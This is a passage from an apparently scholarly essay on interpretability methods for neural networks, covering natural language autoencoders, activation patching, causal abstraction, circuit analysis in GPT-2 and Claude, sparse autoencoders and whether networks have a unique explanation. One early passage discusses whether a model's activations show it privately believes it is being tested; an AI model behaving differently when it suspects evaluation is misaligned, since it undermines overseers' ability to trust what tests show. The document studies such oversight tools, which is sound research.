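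Such a tool's descriptions can draw on information in the activation that isn't in the text the model was reading. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a case in which three models with different secret words read the same text, and the verbaliser described their activations differently.

A description that lets a reconstructor recover an activation is not necessarily a good explanation of it. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the description only has to identify the activation. In their example, a description links an activation to apologetic words such as "sorry" and adds that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. If the mention of apologetic words is enough for the reconstructor to produce the activation, the description would score just as high even if the claim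 about bad news were false.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own measurements support the criticism. Their descriptions sometimes contain invented details, such as the name of a king when the text mentions only his dynasty. Deleting a true claim about the text from a description tended to harm reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the pattern was noisy. The rate of invention also did not fall with training.

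Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found more direct evidence that better reconstruction does not always make the tools more useful. They tested the tools on tasks with known answers, such as working out when a book was written. All the scores rose early in training, but some later fell while reconstruction kept improving. They reduced false statements by adding a short final training phase in which another model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. This works for claims that someone can check against the text, but claims about what the model is doing are harder to check. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* declines to call even a wildly implausible description false, because the computation might conceivably match it.

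Anthropic's public announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues more cautiously treat the descriptions as a source of hypotheses to confirm by other means. For example, when an early version of Claude answered English messages in Russian, the descriptions suggested that it took the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. Because the data did not come from the verbaliser, its agreement with the descriptions is independent evidence for them.

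Such confirmation is harder to get for the claim that a model privately believes it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that making a test more realistic reduces how often the descriptions mention testing. Šekrst and Geld reply that an activation would change in the same way if it merely registered that the text looked artificial.

Bazzani and Mossing also cite a 2026 study of whether such tools help predict how a model's behaviour would change if someone edited its prompt. Researchers who used the tools did no better than those who had only the transcript. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances.

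## Testing an explanation by changing the network's internals

Two explanations can predict the same outputs but different effects from changing a number in the middle of the calculation. Such changes are easy to make in a neural network because a researcher can pause a run at any point, overwrite an activation and let the run continue.

### Two ways to add three numbers

Suppose one program adds three numbers as (a+b)+c and another adds them as a+(b+c). They return the same sum on every input, so nobody can tell them apart by comparing their outputs. But given (1, 2, 3), the first program computes 1+2 = 3 before reaching 6, while the second computes 2+3 = 5.

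On (4, 5, 7), the intermediate value is 9 in the first program and 12 in the second. If we copy each value into the same program's run on (1, 2, 3), replacing the original intermediate value, and let the run finish, the first program returns 9+3 = 12 and the second returns 1+12 = 13.

The test distinguishes the two programs only for some inputs. If we copy from a run on (4, 5, 6) instead, the first program returns 9+3 = 12 and the second returns 1+11 = 12, so even a correct intervention with this pair of inputs would not show which program is which.

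Activation patching does the same thing to a neural network. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, illustrate it with three runs of a language model. In the first, the model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", and the researcher stores its activations. In the second, the model completes "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin". In the third, the researcher repeats the Germany prompt but replaces one component's activation with the value stored from the France run. If "Paris" becomes much more probable, that component carries information that affects the answer. Repeating the third run for other components shows which of them matter.

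Millière and Buckner connect this to a theory of causation from the philosophy of science, in which X directly causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y with everything else held fixed. They contrast patching with probing, in which researchers train a small program, called a probe, to read a property from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. If someone threw block letters spelling a word into a pond, a good enough decoder might recover the word from the ripples, even though the pond doesn't use that information.

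Ablation, which switches a component off, is simpler than patching but harder to interpret. A network may spread one piece of information over many units and use each unit for several purposes. Switching off one unit can therefore disrupt several functions, and a drop in accuracy doesn't show which of them mattered. Patching allows a more specific prediction, since researchers have to state which new answer the network will give.

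These experiments still rely on behavioural evidence because, as Williams and colleagues point out, researchers usually infer what a component does from the change in the network's outputs. Interventions help by creating situations in which explanations that previously predicted the same outputs predict different ones.

### Causal abstraction

Patching can show that a component matters without showing what it does. Researchers test a claim about what it does by matching the steps of a proposed algorithm to parts of the network and making the same swap in both. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* describes a network that adds three numbers and a hypothesis that one of its units holds the sum of the first two. If the hypothesis is right, copying that unit's activation from one run to another should change the network's answer exactly as copying a+b changes the answer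 of the first program above.

More formally, let N be the network, H the algorithm, X a variable in H, and Y the activations that supposedly play the part of X. Take two inputs, a base b and a source s. Write N(b; Y←s) for the network's output on b when Y has the value it took on s, and H(b; X←s) for the algorithm's output after the matching swap. H is a causal abstraction of N, under this pairing, if

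N(b; Y←s) = H(b; X←s) for every b and s.

If the algorithm has several variables, the equation must also hold when each takes its value from a different source. When b and s are the same input, the swap changes nothing, so the equation only requires the outputs to agree. Behavioural faithfulness is therefore a special case of causal abstraction. Explanatory faithfulness, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi formally define it, compares activations without changing them, so it does not cover the cases where the inputs differ.

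*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) notes that networks trained on complex tasks are unlikely to satisfy the equation perfectly. Researchers therefore report interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of swaps for which the two sides of the equation agree. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses this accuracy to measure how faithful an algorithm is to a network.

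The three-number example shows how much this measure can differ from ordinary accuracy. Suppose a network adds three digits from 0 to 9 as (a+b)+c, and someone claims that it computes a+(b+c), mistaking the activation that holds a+b for one that holds b+c. The claim predicts every output correctly without a swap, but after a swap its prediction matches the network's output only if a−c is the same in the base and the source, which holds for 6.7% of input pairs.

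A real network can fall between these extremes. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network with two true-or-false inputs that gives the right answer in all four cases. The proposed algorithm has two intermediate variables, each with 16 ordered pairs of inputs to test, for a total of 32 swaps. The network got six wrong, so its interchange-intervention accuracy was 81.25%. After it was trained on one of those six, its accuracy on swaps rose to 100%, but its ordinary behaviour stayed the same, so testing that behaviour could not have detected the change.

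A score like 81.25% has to be compared with a baseline. If a task has only two possible answers, an unrelated algorithm could match the network's output on about half the swaps by luck.

Researchers also have to find the activations to pair with each variable. Stanford AI Lab calls the number of possible pairings "astronomically large", since any group of units might represent the variable. A variable need not correspond to whole units, so *Finding Alignments* rotates the activations into new coordinates, swaps some of those coordinates and rotates back. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) builds such swaps into a general theory. Searching over rotations can find variables that a search over single units would miss, but it also gives a wrong algorithm more chances to fit, which is one reason several explanations may pass the same test.

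### When an activation represents something

A proposed algorithm usually gives its variables a meaning, such as "the sum of the first two numbers" or "this word is a verb". Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, asks what would make such a label correct. In her example, the language model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it treated "waltzes" as a verb. Harding proposes three conditions, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt: the activations carry information about a property, the system uses that information, and the activations could misrepresent the property. She regards them as building blocks for a theory of representation rather than as necessary and sufficient conditions.

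A successful probe is evidence that a system's activations carry information about a property. To test whether the system uses that information, Harding would alter the activations so that every plausible probe recovers less of it, leave them otherwise unchanged, and see whether the system performs worse. To test for misrepresentation, a researcher would change what the activations indicate. For example, the suggestion about "waltzes" would gain support if changing BERT's activations to indicate that the word is a noun made the model accept the sentence.

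It is difficult to change one kind of information inside a network and leave everything else unchanged. To choose "waves" over "wave" in "The man with the children ___ at us", BERT might use both the structure of the sentence and whether each noun is singular or plural. The same activations can carry both kinds of information, so trying to erase one may damage the other. A drop in accuracy would then not show which kind the model had used.

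*Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the condition about misrepresentation, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) finds the condition redundant in its own account of when a model has beliefs. Both papers may be right about the definition, but the condition is still a stricter test than the condition about use. Many kinds of damage would make BERT worse at grammar, but few would make it treat one particular noun as a verb.

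### Clocks and pizzas

Few networks have been tested in this way as much as the addition network. Besides deleting frequencies from it, Nanda and colleagues tested formulas for the neurons in its middle layer. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula in sines and cosines of a single frequency captured over 85% of the variation in the neuron's activations. Replacing these neurons' activations with the formulas' values raised the network's error by only 3% and left its accuracy unchanged. When the researchers then kept only the parts of the formulas that correspond to cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)), the position of the hand after both turns, the error fell by 77%, as one would expect if the rest was noise.

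Nanda and colleagues also used this account to study training by measuring how well partly trained networks did when limited to the five important frequencies. This score began to improve after about 1,400 passes through the training examples, thousands of passes before the network's accuracy on new pairs suddenly rose. So the network had been building its general method while it still seemed only to be memorising.

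Replacing a neuron's activation with a formula tests the value the neuron passes on, not how the neuron computed it. Later work has disputed claims about this middle part of the calculation.

*The Clock and the Pizza* compares two networks that differ in attention, the part of a language model that moves information between positions in the text. In the first, training can adjust how strongly attention weighs each input, while in the second the weighting is fixed. According to the paper, the first is a clock network and the second is a pizza network, which averages the two inputs' points on the circle to get a midpoint inside it. The midpoints for any given answer all lie on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by identifying that line.

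For a candidate answer c, the two procedures give the scores

clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

Both scores are highest at the right answer, and both procedures use the same few frequencies. Deleting those frequencies would ruin either network, so the best-known result about the addition network doesn't show whether it uses the clock or the pizza procedure. The extra factor distinguishes the two. When a and b are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is close to the centre, so it is hard to tell which line the midpoint is on. The scores should therefore depend on the difference between a and b in a pizza network but not in a clock network.

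The two networks differed in just this way. Each uses several circles at once, which makes its errors hard to see, so the researchers restricted the input positions to a single circle. The fixed-attention network's accuracy then fell to zero at particular differences between a and b, while the other network's accuracy did not vary with the difference. The pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the fixed-attention network's scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

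*On the geometry and topology of representations* later re-examined the same two trained networks. It grouped the middle-layer neurons by frequency and studied the pattern that each group forms over all pairs of inputs, rather than the final scores. In both networks, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation, and the points formed the filled disc that comes from adding positions. A theorem in the paper implies that neurons of this kind form either such a disc or a doughnut-shaped surface that keeps the two inputs separate, under assumptions that the paper finds nearly always hold. The paper concludes that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

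This is a serious objection to the claim that the networks use two different algorithms. Their scores do differ, but the difference need not arise where *The Clock and the Pizza* places it. The objection casts doubt on whether the angles have already been added when the information reaches the middle layer. Much of what Nanda and colleagues found still stands, including the circles, the few frequencies and the form of the final scores.

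The abstract algorithm in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* is meant to cover all of these networks. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. If a number from 0 to 90 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10, although either remainder alone would leave several possibilities. Similarly, each group of neurons responds to a set of candidates near the right answer on its own circle. Different frequencies put the numbers in different orders around the circle, so only the right answer is in every group's set.

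An unsuitable analysis tool can hide a simple explanation of a network. Networks can also learn to multiply two numbers and give the remainder, and earlier researchers found that these networks used every frequency, which suggested a much messier method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this result to analysing the networks with waves suited to addition. After division by 7, for example, the powers of 3 from 3¹ to 3⁶ leave remainders of 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Every number from 1 to 6 therefore matches a power of 3, and two of them can be multiplied by adding their exponents: 2 × 6 becomes 3² × 3³ = 3⁵, which leaves 5. When the numbers are arranged by exponent, only a few frequencies remain, and the network turns out to multiply by adding exponents.

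### A circuit in GPT-2

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) made the first large attempt to do this for ordinary language. They studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) found that the model was right 79.7% of the time.

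Wang and colleagues explained the behaviour with a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, components that copy information from one position in the text to another. They sorted the 26 heads into seven classes. Roughly, some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice, others use this to steer attention away from "John", and "name-mover" heads copy the remaining name to the end of the sentence.

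They measured performance by F, the average amount by which the model's score for "Mary" exceeds its score for "John". To test the circuit C against the whole model M, they replaced the outputs of the other heads with averages taken over similar sentences. They used three criteria:

- Faithfulness: C should perform about as well as M. It reached 87% of the model's value of F.
- Completeness: for any set K of heads in the circuit, removing K should leave F about the same in C as in M. This held for many sets, but a search for the worst cases found sets for which the gap was large.
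- Minimality: for every head there should be some set K such that removing the head as well as K makes a noticeable difference to F. Every head passed, though for some the difference was only about 1% of the model's original score.

The 87% is easy to overrate because it compares two averages. A circuit that is too confident about some sentences and not confident enough about others could still score well. Completeness is the harder test, because the circuit must respond to damage as the model does. The large gaps between their responses suggest that other parts of GPT-2 also contribute, and Wang and colleagues said that, by their own criteria, their understanding was still incomplete.

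### Attribution graphs

Finding that circuit for one type of sentence in a small model took a lot of manual work. In 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic described a more general method in *Circuit Tracing*, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model in public use, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

Single neurons in a language model are hard to interpret because each tends to be active in many unrelated contexts. The researchers therefore build a replacement model that keeps the original's attention heads but swaps its neurons for a much larger set of units, called features, trained to reproduce what the neurons contribute. Training also keeps most features inactive at any moment, which makes them easier to label. The replacement for Claude 3.5 Haiku had about 30 million features. People label a feature by looking at the texts that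 activate it, so the labels can be wrong in the same ways as descriptions of neurons.

The replacement for a smaller, 18-layer research model predicted the same next piece of text as the original only about half the time. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add error terms, which make up the difference between what the neurons contributed and what the features reconstruct. They also fix the attention heads' weightings at their values from the original run. The corrected model then gives exactly the original's output for that prompt, but this match is no evidence for the explanation, because the error terms guarantee it.

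An attribution graph displays the corrected calculation. It links the words of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs, and the number on each link measures how much one item directly contributes to the other. The researchers remove the weak links and group related features by hand. An error term can contribute to later steps, but the graph doesn't show what produced it, so any path traced back to an error term stops there.

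One prompt asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas contributed to features for Texas, which, together with features for capitals, contributed to the answer "Austin". The model could instead have learned a direct link from Dallas to Austin. To check, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and switched on features for California taken from another prompt. This was another use of activation patching. The model answered "Sacramento", which would not be expected if it had relied on a direct link from Dallas to Austin.

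In another case, the model was writing the second line of a rhyming couplet. Features for "rabbit", the word that would end the line, were active before the model wrote the line's first word. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". This supports the claim that the model planned the rhyme before starting the line, because the researchers intervened before it had written any of the line.

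The researchers reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then they had explained only a small part of what the model was doing. The published examples, which include a case of mental arithmetic, are therefore selected successes. They show that the method can find real intermediate steps in a large model, but not that it usually will, or that most of the model's behaviour consists of steps as tidy as the one from Dallas to Texas.

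The original method fixed the attention weightings, so it could not explain why a head attended to one word rather than another. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to cover this. Anthropic supported the release of open-source tools that let outside researchers draw such graphs for smaller models with public weights.

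### What a passed test leaves open

When an explanation passes an intervention test, the activations it mentions have the effects it assigns to them, at least for the inputs and changes tested. Such tests rule out many explanations that fit the outputs equally well, but an explanation can still pass for the wrong reason.

One danger is that the intervention puts the network into a state that never occurs in normal use. In the experiments on Claude, for example, researchers often suppressed a feature by setting it to a negative multiple of its usual value. Combining activations from two real runs can also create an unnatural state. A simple example is a network with one input x and three internal units. The first and third units always equal x, the second is always 0, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. In normal runs the output is x, which comes entirely from the third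 unit.

Suppose a researcher thinks that the average of the first two units carries x. With an input of 2, the units are (2, 0, 2) and the average is 1; with an input of 6, the average is 3. The researcher copies the average of 3 into the run on 2 without changing the difference between the two units, which makes the units (4, 2, 2). The output is now 2×2 + 2 = 6, as the researcher predicted. But the hypothesis is false, because the network doesn't use the first unit and the second has no effect in normal runs. The intervention changed the output through the second unit, a path that is normally inactive. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) described this problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*. It is most likely when researchers search through many possible directions for one that works.

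Backup components can also make the results of an ablation misleading. When Wang and colleagues switched off the name-mover heads in GPT-2, the model's preference for the right name fell by only about 5%, because other heads took over. Someone who relied on that ablation alone would have concluded that the name-movers hardly mattered. But an explanation that mentioned only the name-movers could describe normal runs well and still be badly wrong about what the model does after those heads are switched off. For the same reason, switching off the components that produce an unwanted behaviour may not remove it.

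All these scores also depend on the inputs used in the test. If a researcher tested the network that adds three digits only on inputs where a equals c, the false claim that it computes a+(b+c) would pass every swap, raising its score from 6.7% to 100%. Real tests can be narrow in a similar way. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) evaluates circuits that automatic methods found in GPT-2 for the task with John and Mary, each limited to 5% of the model's connections. With one method, a circuit found on sentences with two names had a faithfulness score of 0.07 on two-name sentences and −0.62 on three-name sentences. Searching on three-name sentences instead did not help, since the resulting circuit scored −0.85 on those same sentences.

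## Whether a network has one correct explanation

A proposed explanation of a network can be called *the* mechanism only if it passes an intervention test and its rivals fail. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data and the model's assumptions allow only one value for it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to interpretability, where an explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that fits the evidence and meets the criteria for a valid explanation.

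Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that a network has only one ur-explanation, the ideal account of its computations. They use the no-miracles argument to infer from an account's success that it is approximately true. They then conclude that the account is also unique, but give no separate support for this. If two incompatible accounts succeeded equally well, the no-miracles argument would support both.

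### Counting explanations in a tiny network

To find out whether this happens, Méloux and colleagues used networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. They searched it in two ways.

The first search began with circuits. The researchers listed every possible sub-network, deleted everything outside each one in turn, and checked whether what remained still computed XOR. Eighty-five sub-networks did so perfectly. The researchers then searched each of these circuits layer by layer for logic gates, such as AND and OR, that fitted the neurons' activations. The average circuit had about 536 consistent gate assignments, for a total of 45,543.

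The second search began with algorithms. Méloux and colleagues listed 56 formulas for XOR, chose two, and looked for groups of neurons that could correspond to each formula's intermediate steps. They accepted a pairing of neurons with steps only if every swap of activations had the same effect in the network as in the formula. Both formulas had pairings that met this test, 159 in total.

Larger networks had more explanations. The median number of circuit interpretations was 38 in networks with two neurons per layer and 910,000 in networks with five. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, which would make sense if the extra gates left fewer parts of the network unused. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

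The disagreement is smaller than these numbers make it look. Suppose a neuron adds the two inputs, so its activation is 0 for (0, 0), 1 for (0, 1) and (1, 0), and 2 for (1, 1). If we count any activation above 0.5 as "true", the neuron is an OR gate. If we raise the threshold to 1.5, it is an AND gate. Both readings can pass if other neurons supply the distinction that each leaves out. Méloux and colleagues would count them as incompatible because they assign different gates to the same neuron, but both follow from the neuron adding its inputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could also object that explanatory faithfulness requires predicting the activation itself, which neither reading does.

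That objection is weaker against the two formulas that passed every swap, because a swap tests how a group of neurons affects the answer. But a network might contain the intermediate steps of both formulas, in different places.

### Two pathways to one answer

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) analyses one of the simplest systems with this kind of redundancy. The input X is 0 or 1. Parts A and B each copy X, and the output is 1 if A or B is 1, so the output always equals X.

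A standard way to test a circuit is to set everything outside it to 0 and check whether the output is still correct. The circuits containing only A, only B, and both A and B all pass. If we prefer the smallest circuit, A alone and B alone are tied. Swapping A and B leaves the system unchanged, so no preference that treats the two parts alike can break the tie.

A further experiment can tell these explanations apart. If we set X to 0 and force A to be 1, the system outputs 1, but someone who believes that only B matters would predict 0. Similarly, forcing B to be 1 refutes the explanation that mentions only A. Only the circuit with both parts predicts every result, so this system has one correct explanation among the candidates. The standard test failed to single it out, and a preference for small circuits would have excluded it.

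In GPT-2, other attention heads similarly took over when Wang and colleagues switched off the heads that normally supply the name. *Dead Salmons* shows that, if some candidate explanation predicts every result correctly, adding experiments can shrink but never enlarge the set of candidates that fit perfectly. In a large network, however, nobody knows beforehand which experiments will distinguish between the pathways.

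### When the translation can be anything

More experiments don't help identify the correct explanation if researchers can adjust the explanation to fit any result. Tests of causal abstraction, which compare the effects of swapping values in an algorithm with the effects of matching swaps in a network, have this weakness. Researchers usually translate the network's activations into new coordinates before a swap. Most use a rotation or something equally simple, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the translation to be simple.

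Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the translation can be any reversible function, every network that solves a task counts as implementing every algorithm for that task. The proof needs a few assumptions that they consider reasonable, most importantly that different inputs always produce different activations at each layer, and that some choice of activations at each layer would lead to any given output.

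For example, suppose someone falsely claims that the network that adds three digits as (a+b)+c computes a+(b+c). If all three digits are still recoverable from its activations, we can choose a translation that calculates b+c and stores it in one coordinate, keeping the rest of the information in the others. For the inputs (1, 2, 3), we replace b+c with 12, its value for (4, 5, 7). If the claim were true, the network would now output 1+12 = 13. When we translate back, we can map this new combination of coordinates to any unused activations from which the rest of the network outputs 13. The network then gives the predicted output, and we can arrange the same for every other swap. The translation does the calculation that the claim attributes to the network, so we learn nothing about the network when the claim passes the test.

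Sutter and colleagues found that such translations are often learnable in practice. They used language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and sentences like the one about John and Mary. Their algorithm's one intermediate variable recorded the order of the names. With a flexible translation, the algorithm matched the models on 100% of swaps, even when the models had random weights and could not do the task. With a rotation, the match was nearly perfect only in a fully trained model.

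The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but not that training can find it. In another task, one of the algorithms stayed near 50% with every kind of translation Sutter and colleagues tried. A translation also scored low when they tested it on names that were not in its training data. This suggests it would be useful to require that a translation keep working on new kinds of input. Ordinary held-out examples are too easy a test, since the flexible translations did well on them.

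The other obvious remedy is to restrict the translations. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) do this in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, where they define a system as implementing an algorithm if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the system after some translation from a suitable class. They leave open which classes are suitable.

One of their examples shows why the choice is difficult. The task is to say whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. One circuit checks each pair and compares the results. A second circuit checks the first pair but computes the final answer directly from all four objects, so no part of it holds the result for the second pair. We can still recover that result by comparing the first check with the final answer, so under a permissive definition the second circuit implements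 the first. But we would have to rewire the second circuit to change the result for one pair without affecting the other. A definition that allowed only rotations would exclude this translation.

Some evidence supports using rotations. In a trained network that solved the same task, researchers could not match the steps of the first circuit to groups of neurons, but they succeeded after a rotation. In August 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no language model that stored a causal variable in a way that linear methods could not recover. But they cite small networks that store a sequence of symbols in a clearly non-linear way, using a direction for each symbol's identity and an order of magnitude for its position. Allowing only rotations would miss this mechanism.

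So the restriction makes the test informative again, but only if we have independent reason to think the network stores information this way. Sutter and colleagues note that we can't use a test that assumes how networks encode information to find out how they encode it.

### What sparse autoencoders assume

Researchers who have no algorithm in mind often use a sparse autoencoder to look for variables. This is a small network that rewrites an activation h, a list of numbers from one layer, as a much longer list f in which most entries are zero. It then tries to rebuild h:

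f = ReLU(Wh + b)

ĥ = Vf + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In the original design, training adjusts W, V, b and c to reduce the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · Σ fᵢ

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activation. The second term grows with the entries of f, and λ sets its weight. Each entry of f is called a feature and has its own direction, given by a column of V. A newer design, TopK, keeps only the k largest entries of f.

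The design assumes that an activation is a sum of separate contributions, that few are present at once, and that each lies along a single direction. The researcher also chooses the number of features, so the features are partly a product of the settings.

Networks need not satisfy these assumptions. The addition network places numbers on a circle, and describing a position on a circle takes two directions. Sutter and colleagues mention evidence that language models also place the days of the week on a circle. A sparse autoencoder has to approximate a circle with a set of separate directions, like the spokes of a wheel, and two training runs might produce spokes at different angles.

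Different training runs give different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random initialization on the same activations from the language model Llama 3 8B. Autoencoders with about 131,000 features each shared only 30% of them. TopK autoencoders varied more than the original kind. They conclude that we should treat the features as a useful way to divide up activations, rather than as a complete list of what the model "truly" uses.

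Later work makes the 30% look less damaging. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in another run. The stable features contributed most to rebuilding the activations and preserving the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare details of spelling or form. Using artificial data with a known structure, they also found that different runs could recover the same plane or other small space but divide it along different, arbitrary directions, as the example of the spokes would lead us to expect.

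Stability is still weak evidence that a feature is real. All the runs share the same assumptions, so they can share the same mistakes.

### The dead salmon

A feature that makes sense to people is weak evidence too. According to *Dead Salmons*, Heap and colleagues found in 2025 that sparse autoencoders produce apparently interpretable features even from language models with random weights. These models are untrained, so the features cannot reflect anything learned in training.

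The title of *Dead Salmons* refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose signal predicted the emotional content of the photographs. The analysis checked so many places that some matched by chance, and it did not correct for this. *Dead Salmons* argues that interpretability researchers should treat their findings as statistical claims and test them against alternatives.

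The most direct alternative is a network with the same design and random weights. Researchers apply their method to the trained network and to B random ones, and compute

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

A small p means random weights would rarely score this well. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

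*Dead Salmons* applies this test to probes. At every layer of BERT, probes could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance, but not significantly better than probes on 100 random versions of BERT. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, beat those on the random versions only in the middle layers. The other layers also contained this information, but much of it was already in the numbers that represent each word, and it survived the random calculations. So if we compare probes only with chance, we credit the network with information that it just passed along.

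In a third experiment, probes read the latitude and longitude of places from a small language model. Much of this information was also present at the start, but the probes did clearly better on the final layers than on random ones. The test can therefore confirm a finding as well as undermine it.

A network with random weights is a weak baseline, and *Dead Salmons* suggests others, such as partly trained versions of the same network or versions with only one block randomised. Each comparison tests a different possible source of a result. None of them shows that an explanation is unique, because two rival explanations can both do better on the trained network than on a random one.

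### Choosing by explanatory virtues

*Evaluating Explanations* proposes choosing between rival explanations by their "explanatory virtues", qualities such as simplicity that are supposed to make an explanation more likely to be true. The proposal is motivated by two published explanations of the same model that both looked valid but contradicted each other.

One of these virtues is being hard to vary. Let P(data | E) be the probability that explanation E gives to the data, and let k(E) measure E's complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit to it would increase

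log P(data | E) − k(E)

This formula could deal with the flexible translations if k(E) measured the complexity of the translation as well as the algorithm. A translation that works for every algorithm is close to a lookup table of all the inputs, so it would be enormously complex. But Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to trade accuracy against complexity, and say that researchers who faced the same problem with probes never solved it. The formula does specify a tradeoff, but complexity depends on the language used to describe the network. For example, the networks that multiply by adding exponents looked messy until someone described them with the right waves.

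The simplest explanation can also be wrong. In the system with two pathways, each of the smallest circuits leaves one pathway out. Training has no general mechanism for removing redundant parts, so we should expect the same problem in real networks. Méloux and colleagues found that preferring sparse circuits didn't single out one explanation either.

Geiger and colleagues describe a case where simplicity seems more attractive. Suppose a network compares pairs of objects almost perfectly but treats one mismatched pair as a match. An algorithm with that exception written into it would fit the network exactly. The simpler algorithm without the exception fits slightly worse, but it lets us say that the network misrepresents this pair, which seems to explain the error. The gain in intelligibility may justify the loss of accuracy, but it is not evidence that the network follows the simpler algorithm.

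The virtue that *Evaluating Explanations* calls fruitfulness is more useful for finding the truth. A fruitful explanation predicts data that nobody had when it was proposed. Both successful checks in the earlier examples used new data. Forcing A to be 1 exposed the flaw in the explanation that mentioned only B, and testing new names exposed the flaw in the flexible translation.

### What follows if many explanations pass

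None of these results supports the conclusion that networks have no mechanisms to find. Every run of a network is a definite series of calculations, and changing one of them has a definite effect. The theorem about flexible translations would also apply to a network that someone had built by hand and understood completely, provided it met the theorem's assumptions.

A better-supported conclusion is that a network has several true descriptions. We can describe a neuron that adds its inputs as an OR gate at one threshold and an AND gate at another, and we can divide a plane of activations along many pairs of directions. These descriptions don't contradict each other once we say what each leaves out. According to *Dead Salmons*, once researchers have fixed their questions, the permitted forms of answer and the measure of error, how well each answer scores is a fact about the network.

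Other rival explanations contradict each other. "Only A matters" and "only B matters" predict different results when someone forces A to be 1, so at most one of them can be right, and in fact neither is. A correct explanation exists here, but the usual test, which checks whether a circuit can produce the right outputs alone, is too weak to find it. I think many of the competing circuits are probably like this, because redundant parts make that test easy to pass. A realist like Ayonrinde or Jaburi can accept this, but needs better experiments before claiming to have found a particular network's mechanism.

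There could also be rival explanations that no experiment could distinguish. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. In physics, one can at least imagine a hidden fact that favours one of them. This is harder to imagine for a neural network, because researchers can read and change every activation. If two accounts agreed about the effects of every possible change, they would differ only in how they divide up the calculation, and it is unclear what further fact could make only one of them correct.

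*Dead Salmons* recommends reporting all the explanations that fit equally well, rather than an arbitrary one, until someone finds experiments that distinguish between them.

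## When an accurate explanation is too complex to understand

Anyone with access to a network has an accurate explanation of it in the complete list of its weights and the operations that use them. The language model Llama 3 8B has about eight billion weights. Reading one every second without stopping would take roughly 250 years, and the reader would not understand the model any better at the end. Erasmus and colleagues still count such a list as an explanation. Most people want an explanation they can follow, but one short enough to follow has to leave out or distort part of what the network does. Even the account of the addition network treats most of its middle-layer neurons as pure waves, though they are only approximately pure. Illari wants an explanation both to describe the real mechanism and to be intelligible, but these demands conflict in a large network.

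### Understanding without strict truth

Hempel required the statements in an explanation to be true, a condition philosophers now call factivity. In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez argues that nobody can meet this condition for opaque networks, and that researchers should instead aim for understanding, which can include some falsehood. A subway map distorts the distances between stations and the course of the tunnels so that passengers can follow it, but it still has to show the right lines, stations and intersections. The philosopher Catherine Elgin calls such representations "true enough", meaning accurate in the respects that matter for their purpose.

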